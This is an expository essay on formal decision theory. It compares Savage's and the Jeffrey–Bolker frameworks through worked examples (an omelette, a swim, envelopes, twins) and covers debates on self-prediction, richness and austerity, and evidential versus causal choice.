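Savage introduced his theory with the example of making an omelette. Suppose Fay has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away.

The theory describes her problem with three kinds of object. A state settles the relevant facts that she doesn't control, such as whether the egg is good. An outcome, which Savage calls a consequence, is what she ends up with. An act is a function that assigns one outcome to each state. The table gives probabilities and utilities that Fay might have, with the utilities in brackets.

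| Act | Egg is good (probability 0.8) | Egg is rotten (probability 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette (0) | 8 |
| Saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (6) | 8.4 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, good egg wasted (5) | five-egg omelette (7) | 5.4 |

Fay should use the saucer. The calculation uses the same probabilities in every row, so it works only if the states do not depend on what she does.

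Savage did not assume that people have such numbers in their heads. He began with an agent who ranks acts, and he proved that if the ranking meets certain conditions, there is exactly one probability distribution P over the states, and a utility function u over the outcomes, such that the agent finds act f at least as good as act g exactly when

Σ P(s) · u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) · u(g(s))

Here s ranges over the states, and f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The most important condition is the Sure-Thing Principle, which requires a preference between two acts to depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ.

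A ranking can reveal beliefs. If Fay would rather get $10 when the egg is good than $10 when it is rotten, she must think the egg is more likely to be good. Enough comparisons of this kind determine a precise probability. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Daniel Herrmann (2023) describes Savage's theorem as a way to measure belief and desire from very idealised behaviour.

Fay can give a probability to "The egg is good" because it is a set of states, which are the columns of the table. "I will use the saucer" corresponds to a row, and only columns have probabilities. Her husband could think it 70 per cent likely that she will use the saucer, and she could have a similar opinion about what he will do next, but Savage's framework cannot represent her opinion about what she herself will do.

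An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and acts on, so its choices are events in that world. Herrmann contrasts it with what Demski and Scott Garrabrant call a dualistic agent, which stands outside its environment and affects it only through well-defined channels. A real agent can affect its surroundings in other ways, as when a machine heats the room while computing what to do.

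### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's theorem also requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, including those she can't perform. This is the rectangular field assumption. Fay's table has two states and six outcomes, which gives 6² = 36 functions. She can perform three of them. One of the others produces a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. With ten states and ten outcomes, there are ten billion functions.

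According to *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, Savage's proof of the full theorem also requires events to be closed under infinite combinations, which makes the ranking extremely rich. Savage disliked this requirement but saw no way to avoid it.

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, describe an act that would lead to a nuclear war in wet weather and an alien attack in dry weather. An agent might think both events are possible but be certain that nothing she could do would make them depend on the weather. Savage's framework nevertheless requires her to have a preference between this act and any other.

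The agent could try to imagine being able to perform the act. Richard Jeffrey objected that she would then have to change her views about the causes of war and weather so radically that her answer would be worthless. He first raised this objection against a similar theory of Frank Ramsey's. It is a serious objection to a method of measurement, because the theorem is supposed to recover the agent's present beliefs from her ranking, but to rank this act she must pretend to have different beliefs. Ethan Bolker, who supplied the mathematics for Jeffrey's own theory, thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about things they feel cannot occur.

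The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers do not think rational people must have a preference between every pair of options. Most decision theorists, following Jeffrey, hold a milder version of Savage's requirement, which is only that a person's preferences can be extended coherently to the options she hasn't ranked. Fay's preferences pass this test because her numbers give an expected utility to any of the 36 functions, even if she has never thought about the other 33.

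However, the impossible acts helped determine her probabilities. Suppose we know all of Fay's utilities, but all we know about her preferences among acts is that she ranks the saucer first, the bowl second and throwing the egg away last. Any probability of a good egg between about 0.58 and 0.86 would produce this ranking. To narrow the range, we would have to ask her about more acts. We could use bets on the egg, which are possible acts, but the theorem's guarantee of a single probability relies on the whole field of functions.

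### Richness and austerity

Herrmann and colleagues turn these complaints into two conditions on a model of an agent:

- **Richness.** The model includes every proposition that the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about herself.
- **Austerity.** The model includes only events that the agent thinks are genuinely possible.

They call a model that meets both conditions subjectively naturalist. It is "subjectively" so because the standard is the agent's own view of the world, even if that view is wrong. In his earlier dissertation, Herrmann allows an agent to believe in gods, angels or magic. Edith's ghost therefore belongs in a model of Edith as long as she thinks it might exist, and austerity requires us to remove it once she becomes certain it doesn't.

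Savage's framework fails the richness condition because the agent has no probabilities for her own acts. Herrmann adds that it also treats other propositions unevenly. Fay probably hopes that the egg is good, but the framework doesn't represent this hope because it assigns utilities to outcomes and acts, not to states. It also leaves out how she comes to believe that certain acts are available to her. This hardly matters for most acts. But someone who discovered that she could start a war by making it rain would have learned something very important about the world, and the framework would represent her discovery only as a longer list of options.

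The framework lacks austerity because it makes the agent rank acts that she is certain nobody could perform, such as controlling a nuclear attack by flipping a coin.

The formal version of austerity excludes every event with probability zero, and a reader of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* pointed out that this may exclude too much. If a physical constant could have any value in a continuous range, each exact value may have probability zero, although one of them must be the true value. This is an objection to using zero probability to identify impossible events, and it gives no reason to make an agent rank acts she really thinks are impossible.

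Both conditions describe what a model would need to represent an agent's whole outlook from the inside. They are not requirements of rationality that Savage overlooked, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that his theory is very useful for other purposes.

### Small worlds and flexible states

Savage meant his theory for small worlds, which are models that leave out most distinctions, and not for everything at once. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Following the first to its extreme would mean surveying every possible course of one's life and choosing a single plan for all of it, which he thought ridiculous. Fay's omelette is a small world whose two states ignore the weather, her health and the rest of the day. Savage thought that deciding what to ignore was a matter of judgement and experience.

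This largely answers the complaint about richness in the kitchen example, because Fay can make good choices about breakfast using a model that contains no theory of herself. It doesn't help when the agent's own choice is relevant evidence, as it may be for a woman who expects her duplicate to do whatever she does. It also doesn't answer the complaint about austerity, because the six-egg omelette with a rotten egg in it belongs to a very small world.

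The reply also does not help anyone who wants to define utility over possible worlds. Savage can leave Fay's choices out because his states and outcomes are deliberately incomplete. A complete world leaves nothing out, so an appeal to small worlds cannot explain why the agent is missing from it.

Another response keeps the mathematics but reinterprets its terms. A reader of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argued that Savage's framework can be rich if we broaden the definitions of state, action and consequence. The mathematics does not require states to be external to the agent, so a state could be whatever combines with the act to produce an outcome, including Fay's mood, her beliefs or what she will do tomorrow.

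This lets the framework represent much of what people believe about themselves, but it does not work for the act that Fay is choosing now. Suppose that one of the states includes her using the saucer. An act assigns an outcome to every state, so "bowl" must assign this state an outcome of using the bowl when she uses the saucer instead. We could assign an arbitrary outcome, but that would add an impossible event to the model, which austerity rules out.

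A more promising way to keep Savage's theory is to treat it as a special case of a more general one. Johanna Thoma notes that Richard Bradley has derived it this way by extending the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which acts are events like any others. On this view, Fay can keep using her table when nothing depends on her opinion of herself.

### Wanting the chair but not wanting to take it

In Savage's framework, an act matters only because of its outcomes. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued in 1997 that people also care about the act of choosing. In his example, you spot the most comfortable chair at a garden party. You would be delighted if the host made you sit in it, but if the choice is yours, you may take a worse one. Sen calls preferences that depend on who does the choosing "chooser-dependent".

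Suppose a guest gives a utility of 10 to having the best chair because the host insisted, 7 to having the second-best chair and 4 to having taken the best chair herself. If her utility depended only on where she ended up sitting, the best chair would have to be worth both more and less than the second-best. Sen rejects the suggestion that she is concerned about the other guests' comfort. The same people could end up in the same chairs either way, and she would still prefer not to have been the one who chose.

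Sen therefore distinguishes a culmination outcome, such as sitting in the best chair, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes the act of choice. With comprehensive outcomes, the guest's three utilities are consistent.

Outcomes that include the agent's own choices fit badly into Savage's framework, however. One outcome is now "she has the best chair without having chosen it". The rectangular field includes a function that assigns this outcome to every state, so the guest must rank an act by which she chooses to have the best chair without having chosen it. This act would be impossible however the world worked, whereas an act that made wars depend on the weather is impossible because of how wars start.

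Vittorioemanuele Ferrante (2008), in *“Chooser dependant” preferences, and attitudes de se*, raises another worry about enlarging outcomes. Whenever someone's choices seem to break a consistency rule, we could claim that the options were not really the same, so no choices would ever count against the rule. He thinks we should decide what the objects of preference are before we test the rules. His own proposal draws on Lewis's view that the object of a desire is a property one wants to have.

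Ferrante first separates two things that Sen's example runs together. Taking a chair and being given it are different events, with different beginnings, and an ordinary description of the world can distinguish them. But Ferrante thinks that it also matters to the guest that *she* is the one who takes it. He compares three sentences that Sen himself might consider at the party:

- The winner of the 1998 Nobel prize in economics takes the most comfortable chair.
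- Amartya Sen takes the most comfortable chair.
- I take the most comfortable chair.

Sen won that prize, so the same event would make all three true. Yet he might approve of the prizewinner having the best seat and be embarrassed at the thought "I take it". Ferrante concludes that the embarrassment belongs to a self-locating preference. Sen wants to avoid having the property of taking the best chair. A utility function over centered worlds can represent this, because it assigns numbers to positions in a world.

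Ferrante's evidence matches what common sense would lead us to expect Sen to feel, and for most guests the first distinction is enough. A guest who knows who she is can prefer worlds in which the host gives her the chair. The self-locating part becomes visible when someone fails to recognise themselves, as Perry did in the supermarket. A tired guest who sees in a mirror that somebody has taken the best seat may mildly disapprove until she realises she is looking at herself, and then feel ashamed.

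Sen's point does not depend on Ferrante's analysis. Whether or not the preference is self-locating, the guest cares about what she chooses as well as what she ends up with, so her utility function must be able to depend on her choice.

### Can an agent predict what she is still deciding?

It is less clear that the agent can assign probabilities to her own choices. If Fay had probabilities for complete worlds, she would also have one for using the saucer, namely the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which she uses it. Yet several philosophers hold that deliberation "crowds out" prediction, so that while she is deciding, she cannot have any probability for what she will do.

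Herrmann surveys this dispute. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that nearly anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things under one's own control, and Isaac Levi defended a similar view for many years. James Joyce and Alan Hájek disagree. Hájek ended a paper on the subject by assigning a probability to a choice of his own, writing that he was about to have a glass of wine and was "highly confident, but not certain" that he would choose the red.

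Spohn argued that an agent's probabilities for her own acts would play no role in her decision. Fay compares 8.4 with 8 and 5.4, and none of these numbers depends on how likely she is to use the saucer. She therefore doesn't need such probabilities for her table, but as Wlodek Rabinowicz pointed out, that doesn't show that she cannot have them. He also suggested that they could be useful, since Fay can reasonably spend less time considering throwing the egg away if she thinks she is very unlikely to do it. Joyce thinks they have a more basic role. To see an act as under her control, an agent must believe that deciding to do it would cause her to do it, and he argues that she cannot have the probabilities this belief involves without also having probabilities for the act.

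A second argument relies on betting. The odds at which someone will bet on an event usually show how probable she thinks it is. Suppose we offer Fay a bet that she will use the bowl, with a net gain worth 0.5 to her if she wins. She will accept the bet and use the bowl, because 8 + 0.5 is more than 8.4. The size of the possible loss makes no difference, since she can make sure that she wins. Her willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds, so Spohn concluded that it reveals no probability.

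Rabinowicz and Hájek reply that the offer has changed what it was supposed to measure. Before we offered the bet, Fay may have thought it unlikely that she would use the bowl, and she now has a new reason to use it. They add that the argument would also rule out probabilities for future choices, since we could equally well offer her a bet on what she will cook next Sunday. Most people who deny probabilities for present choices accept them for future ones. I think this reply succeeds, because it is a mistake to identify a belief with a disposition to bet when the bet gives the agent a reason to make the belief true or false.

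Levi's other argument is harder to answer. In Joyce's reconstruction, it has two premises:

1. An agent who gives probabilities to her present acts must, if she is rational, give a probability of zero to any act that is not among the best.
2. Once she gives an act a probability of zero, she no longer regards it as available.

Once Fay has worked out that the saucer is best, and is certain that she will do what is best, she must be certain that she will use the saucer. She then cannot regard the bowl, or any other inferior act, as available, so the advice to choose the best available act rules nothing out. Levi thought that principles of rational choice can guide someone only if they can rule something out, so he gave up the agent's probabilities for her own acts.

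Frederic Schick showed that the problem arises for anyone who knows the rule by which they will choose and has all the information the rule requires, even if they don't expect to choose rationally. So making Fay less sure of her own rationality is not enough to avoid it.

Joyce replies that Fay reaches this certainty only when she has finished deliberating, and that until then all three acts can have probabilities between zero and one. Joyce also argues that premise 2 is false, because Fay's certainty that she won't use the bowl rests on her decision not to, and she could change that decision. Hájek similarly holds that someone who is certain to choose the red wine is still able to choose the white.

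Herrmann accepts the first reply and rejects the second. If Fay is certain that she will not change her mind, he argues, then her own theory of the world does not contain an ability to change it anyway, so Joyce and Hájek violate austerity. Spohn and Levi violate richness, because they leave the agent's acts out of her beliefs. Herrmann instead explains control by how probabilities change during deliberation. An agent takes herself to control something, roughly, if she expects its probability to rise as she learns that it is more desirable. He calls this desirability tracking.

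Suppose Fay is about to read the date on the egg box and thinks it equally likely to be recent or old.

| What she reads | Probability that the egg is good | Value of bowl | Value of saucer | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent date | 0.95 | 9.5 | 8.85 | uses the bowl |
| Old date | 0.65 | 6.5 | 7.95 | uses the saucer |

Before she looks, she gives each of these acts a probability of 1/2. If the date is recent, the bowl becomes the better choice, and she becomes certain she will use it. So she can predict her behaviour and still see it as a response to what she learns about her options.

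But the probability of something can follow its desirability even when somebody else is in control. Suppose Fay's husband reads the date with her and always puts the egg wherever it would be best for her. The probability that it goes into the bowl would rise and fall in the same way, although she would be doing nothing. Herrmann notes that his condition, as stated, is not about causes, and that one could add a causal requirement like Joyce's. He also admits that, on his account, the agent could never really do anything other than what she does. To Levi, she would be a rational automaton and not a rational agent, and Herrmann is willing to accept this as a consequence of treating her as part of nature.

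Levi's argument also raises a practical difficulty for calculating utility over worlds. If Fay is certain that she won't use the bowl, the value of using it is undefined, so she can't compare it with the value of using the saucer. The value of never having existed is undefined in the same way for someone who is certain that he exists. Someone who agreed with Spohn or Levi could avoid the difficulty by treating conditional probabilities as basic. Fay would then assign probabilities to what would follow from each act without assigning any to the acts themselves.

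Someone on the other side could follow J. D. Sneed, who took up Jeffrey's suggestion and set the probability of the chosen act near one instead of at one, because an agent can only try to do what she has decided. That gives using the bowl a value, but it may be the wrong one. If Fay is almost certain to use the saucer, the egg may be most likely to reach the bowl through a slip of her hand, and the worlds in which her hand slips may have bits of shell in the omelette. Averaging over those worlds would give her the value of the egg reaching the bowl by accident, but she needs the value of choosing the bowl.

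## Can preferences attach to events with no worlds underneath?

In Savage's framework, Fay assigns a probability to the egg's being good but none to her using the saucer. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes as events of a single kind. Fay's using the saucer and the egg's being good are both events, and each has a probability and a desirability, which measures how much she wants it to be true. Ethan Bolker gave Jeffrey's theory a set of axioms under which no event is a complete world.

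Savage listed a refreshing swim with friends as an example of an outcome. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that a swimmer may get cramp and drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. Much the same is true of anything else we might call an outcome, though Broome allows that complete worlds could be an exception. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework does not need the exception, because it has no outcomes whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs.

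### Calculating a desirability

Suppose A and B are events that cannot both happen. The desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by probability:

des(A or B) = [P(A) · des(A) + P(B) · des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Greta may go swimming with friends this afternoon. She gives a probability of 0.2 to a swim in warm water, which has a desirability of 10 for her, and 0.3 to a swim in cold water, which has a desirability of 0. The desirability of going swimming is then (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.5 = 4.

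The 10 for a warm swim is itself an average, and Greta can divide it up if she wants to.

| Event | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Warm swim | 0.2 | 10 |
| Warm swim without cramp | 0.15 | 12 |
| Warm swim with cramp | 0.05 | 4 |
| Warm swim with cramp, and her friends help her ashore | 0.04 | 6 |
| Warm swim with cramp, and she struggles back alone | 0.01 | −4 |

The last two rows average to (0.04 × 6 − 0.01 × 4) / 0.05 = 4, and the two rows above them average to (0.15 × 12 + 0.05 × 4) / 0.2 = 10. Greta could divide these cases further by which friend helps her, or whether it rains on the way home. But she can also stop at the first row without ever reaching a complete world, because every further division has to average back to 10.

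The formula gives the same answer however we divide an event into non-overlapping parts that together cover it. This property is called partition invariance. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks any reasonable theory of choice must have it. Savage's formula is certain to give the right answer only when the state and the act together settle everything the agent cares about, and people rarely describe real decisions that fully.

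### The axioms

Like Savage, Bolker began with a ranking and asked when numbers could represent it, but his agent ranks events instead of acts.

The events form a Boolean algebra, which means that if A and B are events, so are "not A", "A or B" and "A and B". The algebra includes an event that is certain, T, and an impossible event, F. The agent ranks every event except F. Bolker's algebra also has two special properties:

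- **It is complete.** Any collection of mutually exclusive events, even an infinite one, has a disjunction in the algebra. (The disjunction is the event that at least one of them happens.)
- **It is atomless.** Every event except F has a smaller part that is not F.

An atom is an event that cannot be divided further. An event containing just one world would be an atom, so an atomless algebra has no such events.

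The agent must be able to compare any two events, and her preferences must be transitive. They must also satisfy three conditions:

- **Averaging.** Suppose A and B exclude each other. If she prefers A to B, she ranks "A or B" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
- **Impartiality.** Suppose A, B and C exclude one another, and she is indifferent between A and B but not between A and C. If she is also indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then she is indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every event D that excludes A and B.
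- **Continuity.** Suppose a sequence of events grows or shrinks towards a limit, and she ranks the limit strictly between two other events. From some point on, she ranks every event in the sequence between them too.

Averaging resembles the axiom of independence that Dai questioned, but it is much weaker. Independence applies to gambles with any probabilities we choose, whereas averaging leaves each event with the probability it already has. Greta has to rank "a warm swim or a cold swim" as those swims might actually come about, but she doesn't have to imagine a coin toss that controls the temperature of the sea.

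Impartiality provides a test of whether two events are equally likely. Suppose Greta might go to the cinema instead of swimming, and this also has a desirability of 10. If its probability is 0.2, "the cinema or a cold swim" has a desirability of 4, the same as "a warm swim or a cold swim". If its probability is only 0.1, the desirability of "the cinema or a cold swim" is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. So if she is indifferent between the two disjunctions, she must think the cinema and a warm swim are equally likely. The axiom requires this test to give the same result whichever third event we use in place of the cold swim.

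Broome admits that this explanation assumes the averaging formula that the axioms are supposed to establish, but he notes that one of Savage's axioms has the same weakness. In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk named after Jeffrey's book, Bolker (1998) more bluntly called impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles" and compared it to Euclid's parallel postulate. Without impartiality, a ranking can satisfy averaging even though no single pair of probability and value functions produces that ranking. Bolker left open how much decision theory could be done with weaker assumptions.

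### What the ranking determines

The theorem comes from Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, and the title describes the result. If a ranking on a complete atomless algebra satisfies the axioms, there are a probability function P and a second function V such that the agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when

V(A) / P(A) ≥ V(B) / P(B)

P and V both add up over events that exclude each other, but V can be negative. An event's desirability is V / P. For Greta, a warm swim has a V of 2 and a cold swim has a V of 0, so going swimming has a V of 2. Dividing that by the probability of going swimming, 0.5, gives a desirability of 4 again.

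Every event except F has positive probability. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A, which would violate averaging when the agent prefers A to B. The framework therefore satisfies austerity, the condition that a model should include only events the agent thinks possible. It also avoids the problem of physical constants whose exact values each have probability zero, because an atomless algebra can contain the event that a constant lies in a range without containing an event for each exact value.

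However, the ranking does not fully determine the probabilities. Suppose Greta gives a probability of 0.5 to not swimming at all, which has a desirability of −4. The table shows her numbers beside another set that represents the same preferences.

| Event | Probability | Desirability | Alternative probability | Alternative desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm swim | 0.2 | 10 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Cold swim | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
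| No swim | 0.5 | −4 | 0.4 | −7.5 |
| Warm or cold swim | 0.5 | 4 | 0.6 | 5 |

Both sets rank all events in the same order. In general, we can replace P and des with

P′(A) = P(A) · (c · des(A) + d)

des′(A) = (a · des(A) + b) / (c · des(A) + d)

provided that ad − bc is positive, c · des(A) + d is positive for every event A, and c · des(T) + d = 1. The change to desirability is a fractional linear transformation. In the table, a = 1.5, b = 0, c = 0.05 and d = 1, which is permissible as long as no event has a desirability of −20 or lower. Most other theories require c to be zero, so we can change only the zero point and unit of utility and cannot change the probabilities at all.

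Greta thinks a cold swim is more likely than a warm one according to the first set of numbers, and equally likely according to the second. We cannot tell which is right from her preferences among events. Savage could have found out by offering her prizes that depended on the temperature of the water, but his theorem requires a set of such gambles that includes impossible ones. Bolker and Jeffrey say their own theory allows both sets of numbers because it doesn't use such gambles.

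The probabilities are unique, however, if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, because c must then be zero. Other theories usually exclude unlimited utilities because of the St. Petersburg game, in which ever larger prizes with ever smaller probabilities add up to an infinite expected utility. Broome notes that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework can allow them, because it does not let us assign any probabilities we like to the prizes. Joyce thinks a rational person's desirabilities should be limited anyway, so he expects that the probabilities will not be unique in any realistic case.

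Joyce's solution is to ask the agent what she believes as well as what she prefers. If Greta thinks a warm swim and a cold swim are equally likely, then 0.2 × (1 + 10c) must equal 0.3, so c is 0.05 and only the second set of probabilities remains. Joyce proves that a ranking of events by likelihood determines a unique probability function if it satisfies certain axioms and fits together with the preferences.

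He also argues that we should never have expected preferences to reveal everything a person believes. A Buddhist who had extinguished all her desires could still think some events more likely than others. This is a good reply to the complaint about uniqueness, but it means giving up Ramsey and Savage's hope of deriving the laws of probability from rational preference alone.

### Starting from what the agent can think about

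*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* uses the framework as an alternative to reductive utility, which starts from the universe. Demski starts instead from the agent, whose beliefs and desires are about whatever it can think about. Tables and chairs then have the same status as quarks, because the agent infers both from its experience.

"I have a warm swim" is already an event with its own probability and desirability, so Greta doesn't need a detector that can find a warm swim in a list of particle positions. If she later learns some physics, she can add events about particles, and their desirabilities must be coherent with those of the events she already has.

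In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a world would be an event so specific that nothing could be added to it, and there may be no such events. Lewis's theory uses the equation that expresses an event's value as an average to define the values of events in terms of the values of worlds, whereas here the equation is a consistency condition on the values of events, none of which is more basic than the others. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

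The assumption that there are no atoms is strong, because it rules out every finite algebra. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an imaginary robot with beliefs and desires about only 50 logically independent propositions. These propositions can be true or false in 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion, combinations, which are the atoms of the robot's algebra. The atoms work just like worlds, since their probabilities and utilities determine those of every other proposition.

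But they are no more complete than the four worlds in Anna's table, since they leave open everything outside the 50 propositions. In the discussion of his essay, Demski argued that an agent never finishes imagining a world, because it can always add a fact it hadn't considered. An atomless algebra represents this openness by including all the further distinctions from the start. This is an idealisation, because no real agent has infinitely many events in mind. But Jeffrey's approach doesn't require this assumption. Demski notes that Jeffrey does not seem to have been committed to it, and that Zoltan Domotor has generalised the axioms considerably.

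### Can we recover the worlds?

An average is normally an average of something, so one might suspect that the worlds are still there. Broome himself introduces events as sets of worlds. And Bolker's standard example of a ranking that satisfies averaging starts with a function f that gives a value to every point in a space. The desirability of an event is the average of f over the points in it:

des(A) = (1 / P(A)) · ∫_A f dP

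The Radon–Nikodym theorem also lets us go in the other direction, from V to a function on points. We first represent Bolker's algebra as a collection of sets of points, treating two sets as the same event if they differ only by a set of probability zero. Because V is zero wherever P is zero, the theorem guarantees a function f whose integral over every event A is V(A). This function, which we can call a utility density, looks very much like a utility function over worlds.

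But the desirabilities of events do not determine the value of f at any particular point. Suppose Greta spins a wheel that is equally likely to stop anywhere between 0 and 1. She gets nothing if it stops below 0.5 and a prize worth 10 if it stops above. Then f is 0 below 0.5 and 10 above, and the event that the wheel stops between 0.4 and 0.6 has a desirability of 5. We could set f at exactly 0.5 to 0, 10 or a million without changing the desirability of any event, because a single point has probability zero. We could do the same at any other point, such as 0.7. If each point represents a world, Greta's preferences do not give any single world a determinate value.

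A defender of worlds could try to find these values by taking narrower and narrower intervals. All the short intervals around 0.7 have desirability 10, so perhaps f must be 10 there. This method relies on the distances between points on the wheel, which are not part of the algebra. It also fails at 0.5, where intervals ending at the point have desirability 0, those beginning there have 10, and those centered there have 5.

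A reader of Demski's essay proposed a different way to recover worlds. He suggested extending an incomplete algebra to its completion, which adds the missing disjunctions, and taking worlds to be the smallest events in the completion other than F. His example was an algebra whose events each depend on finitely many bits of an infinite string. He thought the smallest events in its completion would be the individual strings.

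Completing an atomless algebra does not produce smallest events, because the completion is also atomless. Every event in the completion, apart from F, contains some event other than F from the original algebra, and that event can always be divided further. Bolker's algebra is already complete, so completing it adds nothing.

The infinite strings are in fact ultrafilters. An ultrafilter is a collection of events that meets three conditions:

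1. For every event E, it contains either E or "not E", but not both.
2. If it contains A and B, it contains "A and B".
3. If it contains A, it contains every event that A implies.

An ultrafilter is thus a consistent set of answers to every question the agent can ask, which is close to what we mean by a possible world.

Ultrafilters can even have utilities. Suppose the utility density has an upper and a lower limit, and divide its range into bands of width 0.1. These bands divide T into finitely many events, and the ultrafilter contains exactly one of them. Every part of that event has a desirability within the band. As we make the bands narrower, they close in on a single number, which we can treat as the ultrafilter's utility. On Greta's wheel, some ultrafilters place the result above 0.5 but closer to it than any distance we can name, and these have a utility of 10. Others place it just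 as close below 0.5 and have a utility of 0. Demski had heard that ultrafilters could turn desirabilities into a utility function over worlds, but he could not find the construction.

So the framework does not prove that there are no worlds, and someone who believes in them can add them, but the added worlds are odd. If we divide the wheel into halves, then quarters, then eighths, and so on, an ultrafilter contains one event from each stage. The probabilities of these events shrink towards zero, so the only event that is part of all of them is F. In Bolker's algebra, the events in the ultrafilter therefore cannot all happen together. The usual proof that such ultrafilters exist relies on the axiom of choice and does not describe any of them, so Greta could not use one to decide whether to swim. The values of these worlds also come from the desirabilities of events, whereas reductive utility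 starts with the values of worlds.

### Events about "me" and "today"

The framework easily handles the case of the women in identical rooms. Each woman can consider the event "I am in room 1", and the axioms don't require an event to be a set of uncentered worlds. World W, in which room 1 is warm and room 2 is cold, is also an event for her. It has two parts, "W, and I am in room 1", with a desirability of 10, and "W, and I am in room 2", with a desirability of 0.

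W still has only one number, as it did when her utility function was defined over worlds, but she now assigns numbers to its parts too. A complete physical description of her world is another event that she can divide further. This solution is much the same as using centered worlds, and an ultrafilter of her algebra would specify a center as well as a world. The solution does not help Carla, whose preferences conflict over time however we represent them.

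"Today" is more troublesome because it refers to a different day each time the agent uses it. In the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a reader gave the following example:

1. Every day for a week, you wake up and choose one of two envelopes. One contains $100 and the other is empty.
2. After you choose, you lose your memory of the day. You receive your winnings at the end of the week.
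3. On the first day, the envelope with the money is chosen at random. On every later day, the money goes into the envelope you did *not* choose the day before.
4. You have no way to randomise your choices.

Suppose you think the probability that the money is in envelope 1 today is 1/2. Choosing envelope 1 every day should then win $350 on average. But you wake up in the same state of mind each day, so you will make the same choice each time and can win only on the first day, for an average of $50. If you decide instead that the money is probably in envelope 2, you will choose envelope 2 every day, and the money will nearly always be in envelope 1.

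The reader concluded that no probability is right, because "today the money is in envelope 1" is not a genuine event. It can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday of the same experiment. This challenges the richness condition, which requires a model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider.

The authors first replied that someone choosing between the envelopes clearly considers where the money is, so her model should include the proposition. Richness does not require her probability for it to be accurate. When the reader pressed the point, the authors agreed that "today" needs a precise meaning, which centered worlds or probabilities indexed to times might provide. They also accepted that an agent may sometimes be unable to find a stable probability, and that such cases might call for a different model of belief. The reader was not persuaded and thought centered worlds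 were a mistake.

The example combines two problems, and the Jeffrey–Bolker framework can solve one of them. The probability that the money is in envelope 1 depends on your choice, and in this framework your choices are events you can condition on. Suppose you think today is equally likely to be any of the seven days. If you choose envelope 1, the money is in it only if this is the first day and the random choice favoured it, so the probability is 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14. If you choose envelope 2, the probability that the money is in envelope 1 is 13/14. Either choice wins an average of $100 / 14 a day, or $50 over the week, which is correct. If you think you are equally likely to choose either envelope, your overall probability for envelope 1 is still 1/2, but this no longer implies that you will win $350.

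The other problem remains. Your algebra on Tuesday contains a sentence that looks the same as one from Monday but is about a different day. To connect the two, you need a theory of how beliefs about the time should change, which the axioms do not include.

### Does the framework favour evidential decision theory?

The solution to the envelope problem relied on treating your choice as evidence about where the money is. Someone could object that the money is already in one of the envelopes and that your choice today cannot move it. If you have decided on envelope 1, it is almost certainly in envelope 2, so you should switch. (If you decide to switch, the same reasoning will tell you to switch back.)

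This is an instance of a more general objection. The desirability of an act measures how much you would welcome the news that you were going to do it, but the fact that an act would be good news is not always a good reason to do it. Broome illustrates this with a case of Lewis's in which you and your twin must each act nicely or nastily. You care only about your own benefit. You know that you both think alike, and you are 90 per cent sure that she will do whatever you do.

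| Your act | Benefit if she is nice | Benefit if she is nasty | Desirability | Value if her act is independent of yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Nasty | 7 | 1 | 1.6 | 4 |

Acting nicely is more desirable because it is a sign that your twin will act nicely too. According to evidential decision theory, which Jeffrey originally defended, you should choose the most desirable act. But your act has no influence on hers, and you will get more by being nasty whatever she does, so according to causal decision theory you should be nasty. The last column shows the calculation if she is equally likely to be nice or nasty, and being nasty would also have the higher value at any other probability.

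Broome thinks the objection is serious if we use the framework as a theory of decision, but not if we use it as a theory of what is good or bad for someone. You would be right to be pleased to learn that you were going to act nicely, and causal decision theory cannot represent this.

That defends the framework's values but leaves it without a rule for choosing. Joyce, a causal decision theorist, supplies one within the framework. He agrees with Jeffrey that we should evaluate each act on the supposition that we perform it, but he distinguishes two kinds of supposition. We can ask what is likely if we *do* act nicely, which makes the act evidence about the twin. Or we can ask what would be likely if we *were to* act nicely, which changes only what the act would influence. If E₁, E₂ and so on are events of which exactly one must happen, the value of act A is:

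Σ P(Eᵢ ‖ A) · des(Eᵢ ‖ A)

The double bar means "on the supposition that". The formula gives evidential decision theory (the fourth column of the table) with the first kind of supposition, and causal decision theory (the last column) with the second. Either way, the result does not depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Joyce concludes that the two theories agree about rational belief and desire, and disagree only about which kind of supposition to use when choosing.

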